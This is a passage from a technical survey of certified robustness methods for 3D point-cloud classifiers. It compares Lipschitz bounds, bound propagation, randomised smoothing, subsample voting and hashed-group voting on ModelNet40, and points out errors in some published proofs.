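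Splitting would help a Lipschitz certificate too. If we classify the cloud at every second degree of rotation, each certificate has to cover only 1° in either direction, which moves no point in the unit sphere by more than 0.0175. The earlier example network with maximum pooling and a Hausdorff bound of 28.8 then needs a margin of 0.71, and 61 classifications with at least that margin would cover rotations of up to 60° in either direction.

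### Training for the verifier

When points move independently, there are too many parameters to split. Lorenz and colleagues let every coordinate change by up to 0.01 and compared three ways of training. Adversarial training uses attacked examples. Interval training minimises the worst loss that interval bounds allow. These are the results for 256 points.

| Pooling | Training | Accuracy | Share of correct clouds certified |
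|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | ordinary | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | adversarial | 85.6% | 3.2% |
| Maximum | interval | 79.1% | 84.7% |
| Mean | ordinary | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | adversarial | 80.7% | 43.7% |
| Mean | interval | 72.6% | 76.7% |

Locality alone therefore did not make ordinary networks certifiable at this size of change. Training for the certificate did, but it lowered accuracy by 7 points for maximum pooling. Maximum pooling also overtook mean pooling, which Lorenz and colleagues attribute to intervals being less precise for averages. With interval training and 2,048 points, the maximum-pooling network was 77.4% accurate, and they certified 94.9% of the clouds it classified correctly. Multiplying the two gives a certified accuracy of about 73%.

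3DCertify cannot handle PointNet's alignment networks, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *3DVerifier*, enclose such products between linear functions. If $x \ge l$ and $y \le u$, then $(x - l)(u - y) \ge 0$, and rearranging gives

$$xy \le u\,x + l\,y - l\,u.$$

A similar inequality gives the lower limit. They report average certified radii on 100 ModelNet40 clouds, found by repeating the verification with different radii up to ten times per cloud. For a five-layer network with maximum pooling, 1,024 points and no alignment networks, the average certified radius per coordinate was 0.0135, compared with 0.0085 for 3DCertify. Each repetition took 14 seconds, compared with 21 for 3DCertify. An attack needed an average change of 0.0345, about 2.6 times the certified radius. For a nine-layer network with alignment networks, each repetition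 took 128 seconds.

The max-pooling rule printed in the paper is not valid in general. When ranges overlap, it uses the neuron with the highest upper limit as an upper bound for the maximum. In the example above, this gives $\max(x_1,x_2) \le x_2$, which fails at $x_1 = 0.25$, $x_2 = 0$. This may be a misprint, but if the software uses the same rule, its radii for max pooling are not proved.

A later method, MaxLin, builds on 3DCertify but uses different linear bounds for max pooling. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) tests it on seven PointNets for ModelNet40, again with bounded changes to every coordinate, and reports that the new bounds make verification tighter and faster.

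### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that is easier to certify. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, classifies many noisy copies and returns the most frequent label. Let $p$ be the probability of that label under the noise. A theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter from 2019 guarantees the label as long as the total movement, measured in the Frobenius distance, stays below

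$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.84$, the radius is about 0.5.

The theorem gives a Lipschitz certificate for the new classifier, because it implies that $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, as a function of the cloud, has Lipschitz constant at most $1/\sigma$, whatever the weights of the original network. The certificate therefore also covers networks with attention pooling, for which a direct Lipschitz bound may be very large or may not exist.

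In practice, the probability $p$ must be estimated from samples, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, used 10,000 samples for each estimate and limited the chance of error to 0.1%. They proved that smoothing preserves a classifier's invariance to reordering, rotation and shifts. The distance can then be minimised over all these changes, by the same argument used earlier for orderings.

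They tested this on ModelNet40 with rotation-invariant versions of PointNet and the graph-based network DGCNN. They moved each cloud by a total of 0.1 in a random direction and then rotated it. At 2°, the ordinary smoothing certificate covered almost no clouds, while the share covered by the invariance-aware certificate stayed nearly constant up to 10°. The ordinary certificate fails because the clouds are large. Their average Frobenius norm is 19.17, so a 2° rotation about a random axis typically moves them by about 0.55 in total, but with $\sigma = 0.1$ and 10,000 samples, the certified radius cannot exceed about 0.32, even if every noisy copy gets the same label.

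A different kind of smoothing randomises the deformation itself, such as the rotation angle. *3DeformRS* (2022) used it to certify four networks on two datasets against seven deformations. Unlike those of 3DCertify, its certificates did not shrink on larger clouds. *TPC* (2022) uses a similar approach for several classes of transformations and extends it to labelling the parts of an object. Neither gives a guarantee for points that an attacker moves independently.

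### Voting over subsamples

Gaussian smoothing requires the number of points to stay the same. Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, removed this restriction by voting over random subsamples. Suppose a cloud has $n$ points, each subsample has $s$, and an attacker replaces $k$ points. A subsample avoids all the replaced points with probability

$$q = \binom{n-k}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

The remaining share, $1-q$, could switch entirely from the leading label to its closest rival. The lead then shrinks by at most $2(1-q)$, so the label is safe if the lead exceeds this amount.

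With $n = 2{,}048$ points per cloud, $s = 16$ points per subsample and $k = 30$ replaced points, about 21% of the subsamples contain a replaced point, so the leading label must be ahead by 42 percentage points. Liu and colleagues certified 69.7% of all ModelNet40 test clouds against this change, while an existing attack reduced an ordinary PointNet's accuracy to 0%. For deleted points, Liu and colleagues certified 73.4% of the clouds against 50 deletions and 53.5% against 150. Each cloud needed 10,000 subsamples, and the chance of a wrong certificate was at most 0.01%. For a PointNet without alignment networks, the element network would need to process each point only once, because the subsamples can share its outputs.

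Liu and colleagues also report that Gaussian smoothing certified 0% for 30 replaced points, but this result was inevitable given how they converted replacements into distances. They allow each replaced point to move by up to $2\sqrt3 \approx 3.46$, the diagonal of a cube with sides of length 2. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 10,000 samples, the certified radius is at most about 1.5, so smoothing cannot certify even one replaced point. The comparison therefore does not measure how well smoothing works against small movements of all points.

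### Voting over fixed groups

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removed the randomness. It hashes each point's coordinates to assign the point to one of 400 groups, classifies every non-empty group and takes the majority label. Adding or deleting a point affects one group, and modifying a point affects at most two, its old group and its new one. Each affected group can reduce the majority label's lead by up to two votes. If the leading label has 311 votes and the next has 60, the lead is 251, so the prediction stays the same with up to 125 added points or 62 modified ones.

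On ModelNet40 clouds of 10,000 points, Zhang and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 79% against any combination of 50 added, deleted and modified points. They had trained the network on groups of only about 25 points. Classifying a cloud took less than 0.51 seconds.

PointGuard scored 0% in the same test, again because of a parameter choice. Zhang and colleagues set its subsample size to 256 so that both methods had similar accuracy without an attack. With subsamples of 256 out of 10,000 points, PointGuard's formula cannot certify more than 26 modified points, even when every subsample gets the same label. With 16-point subsamples, the limit would be above 400, though accuracy would be lower.

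Certificates based on subsampling or grouping do not cover a tiny movement of every point. Every subsample would contain changed points, and the hash function would assign nearly all the points to different groups.

### A mean of bounded features

Mean pooling gives a similar guarantee without a vote. Suppose no two feature vectors $\phi(v)$ and $\phi(u)$ can be further apart than $D$. Replacing $k$ of $n$ points changes the sum of the features by at most $kD$ and the mean by at most $kD/n$. If the output network has Lipschitz bound $L_\rho$, the label stays the same whenever

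$$L_\rho\,\frac{kD}{n} < \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k < \frac{n \times \text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L_\rho\,D}.$$

For example, if the element network ends in a sigmoid, each of its 64 features lies between 0 and 1, so $D$ is at most $\sqrt{64} = 8$. With $L_\rho = 1.2$ and a margin of 1.8, the label stays the same when any 13 of 100 points are replaced, or any 132 of 1,000. The new points can be anywhere, and the element network needs no Lipschitz bound. Adding $k$ points changes the mean by at most $kD/(n+k)$, so the label also stays the same when up to 15 points are added to a cloud of 100.

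Zhang and colleagues' vote works the same way. Each group contributes a vector with a 1 for its label and zeros elsewhere, and the average of these vectors changes little when few groups change. Maximum pooling lacks this protection because a single new point can raise every feature to its upper limit.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

The newest method for point clouds is FreqCert, from *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025). It connects each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph, sorts the points by their main frequency in that graph, and takes a vote over 32 overlapping slices of the cloud. The paper reports certified accuracy above zero on ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points for total movements of up to about 0.12.

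The proof does not establish these radii. It is meant to show that small movements leave each point in its slice, and that each slice therefore keeps its label. But the points within a slice have still moved, so the classifier receives different coordinates and may return a different label. The proof also uses the inequality $2x + x^2 < x/2$, which is false for every positive $x$. Another algebra error replaces a factor of $1/\sqrt K$ with $\sqrt K$, where $K = 128$ is the number of frequencies. This makes the stated radius 64 times larger than the preceding steps would give.

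Other recent papers relax the guarantee to save computation or tighten the result, but not specifically for point clouds. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) replaces proved neuron ranges with ranges estimated from random inputs, so its bounds hold only with a chosen probability and for a stated share of the region. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calibrates substitutes that take less computation than certificates, with an error rate that holds on average over inputs. It tests them on images and on edits to sequences. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends smoothing by random deletion, making the deletion rate depend on the input's length, which could suit clouds of varying size.

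*Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) provides measurements relevant to Schuchardt and Günnemann's approach, though not certificates. It measures how much the internal vectors of ten point-cloud networks change under rotation and noise in five domains. Rotation-invariant networks were the most stable under rotation but among the least stable under noise in four of the domains. Since smoothing needs a classifier that is robust to noise, invariance may reduce the radius that it is meant to extend.

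Recent papers still cite the older methods. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) cites PointGuard as its example of a certified defence. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists the point-cloud smoothing methods of 2021 and 2022, and describes the shrinking of decision regions under smoothing as an open issue.

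### What a global Lipschitz bound gives up

| Certificate | Limit on sensitivity | Cost per cloud | Guarantee | Measure of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | same for all clouds | one classification | deterministic | distance between sets |
| Bound propagation | computed for each cloud | seconds to minutes | deterministic | distance per point, or angle |
| Gaussian smoothing | same for all clouds | thousands of noisy copies | probabilistic | total distance |
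| Random subsamples | same for clouds of one size | thousands of subsamples | probabilistic | number of points |
| Fixed groups | same for all clouds | 400 small groups | deterministic | number of points |

Only bound propagation computes a separate limit on sensitivity for each cloud. The voting methods fix that limit in advance, as a Lipschitz bound does, and only the lead in the vote depends on the cloud. Replacing the classifier with a vote makes the limit small and known, but usually lowers accuracy. Most of the computation for a Lipschitz certificate happens once per network. Each new cloud then needs only its margin, which helps when a system has to certify many clouds quickly.

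The methods also protect against different changes. If every point in a cloud of 1,000 points in the unit sphere moves by 0.01, the Euclidean norm of the total movement is at most 0.32. Gaussian smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ can certify this change if $p$ is above about 0.74, but grouping and subsampling cannot. If instead one point moves to the opposite side of the sphere, a distance of 2, grouping can certify the change with a lead of only a few votes. Smoothing with 10,000 samples cannot reach a radius that large. A Lipschitz bound for mean pooling handles both changes well, since the EMD is at most 0.01 in the first case and 0.002 in the second.

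The published percentages are not directly comparable. PointCert's 79% is for 50 changed points out of 10,000 (0.5%), and PointGuard's 69.7% is for 30 out of 2,048 (1.5%). Both are shares of all test clouds, whereas 3DCertify's 94.9% is a share of only the correctly classified ones and applies to small movements of every point. 3DVerifier reports an average radius, which does not give the share of clouds certified at any particular distance. The networks and their training also differ.

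A fair test of Lipschitz bounds would use the same ModelNet40 clouds and the same changes as one of these papers. Lorenz and colleagues' setting is the closest match. Changing each coordinate by at most 0.01 moves each point by at most $0.01\sqrt3 \approx 0.0173$, so the EMD and the Hausdorff distance are also at most this large. The example networks with a margin of 1.8 would be certified against this change, since their radii are 0.354 for the mean and 0.044 for the maximum. However, their weights and margin are invented, and a real test would have to compute the radii from the weights and margins of trained networks.
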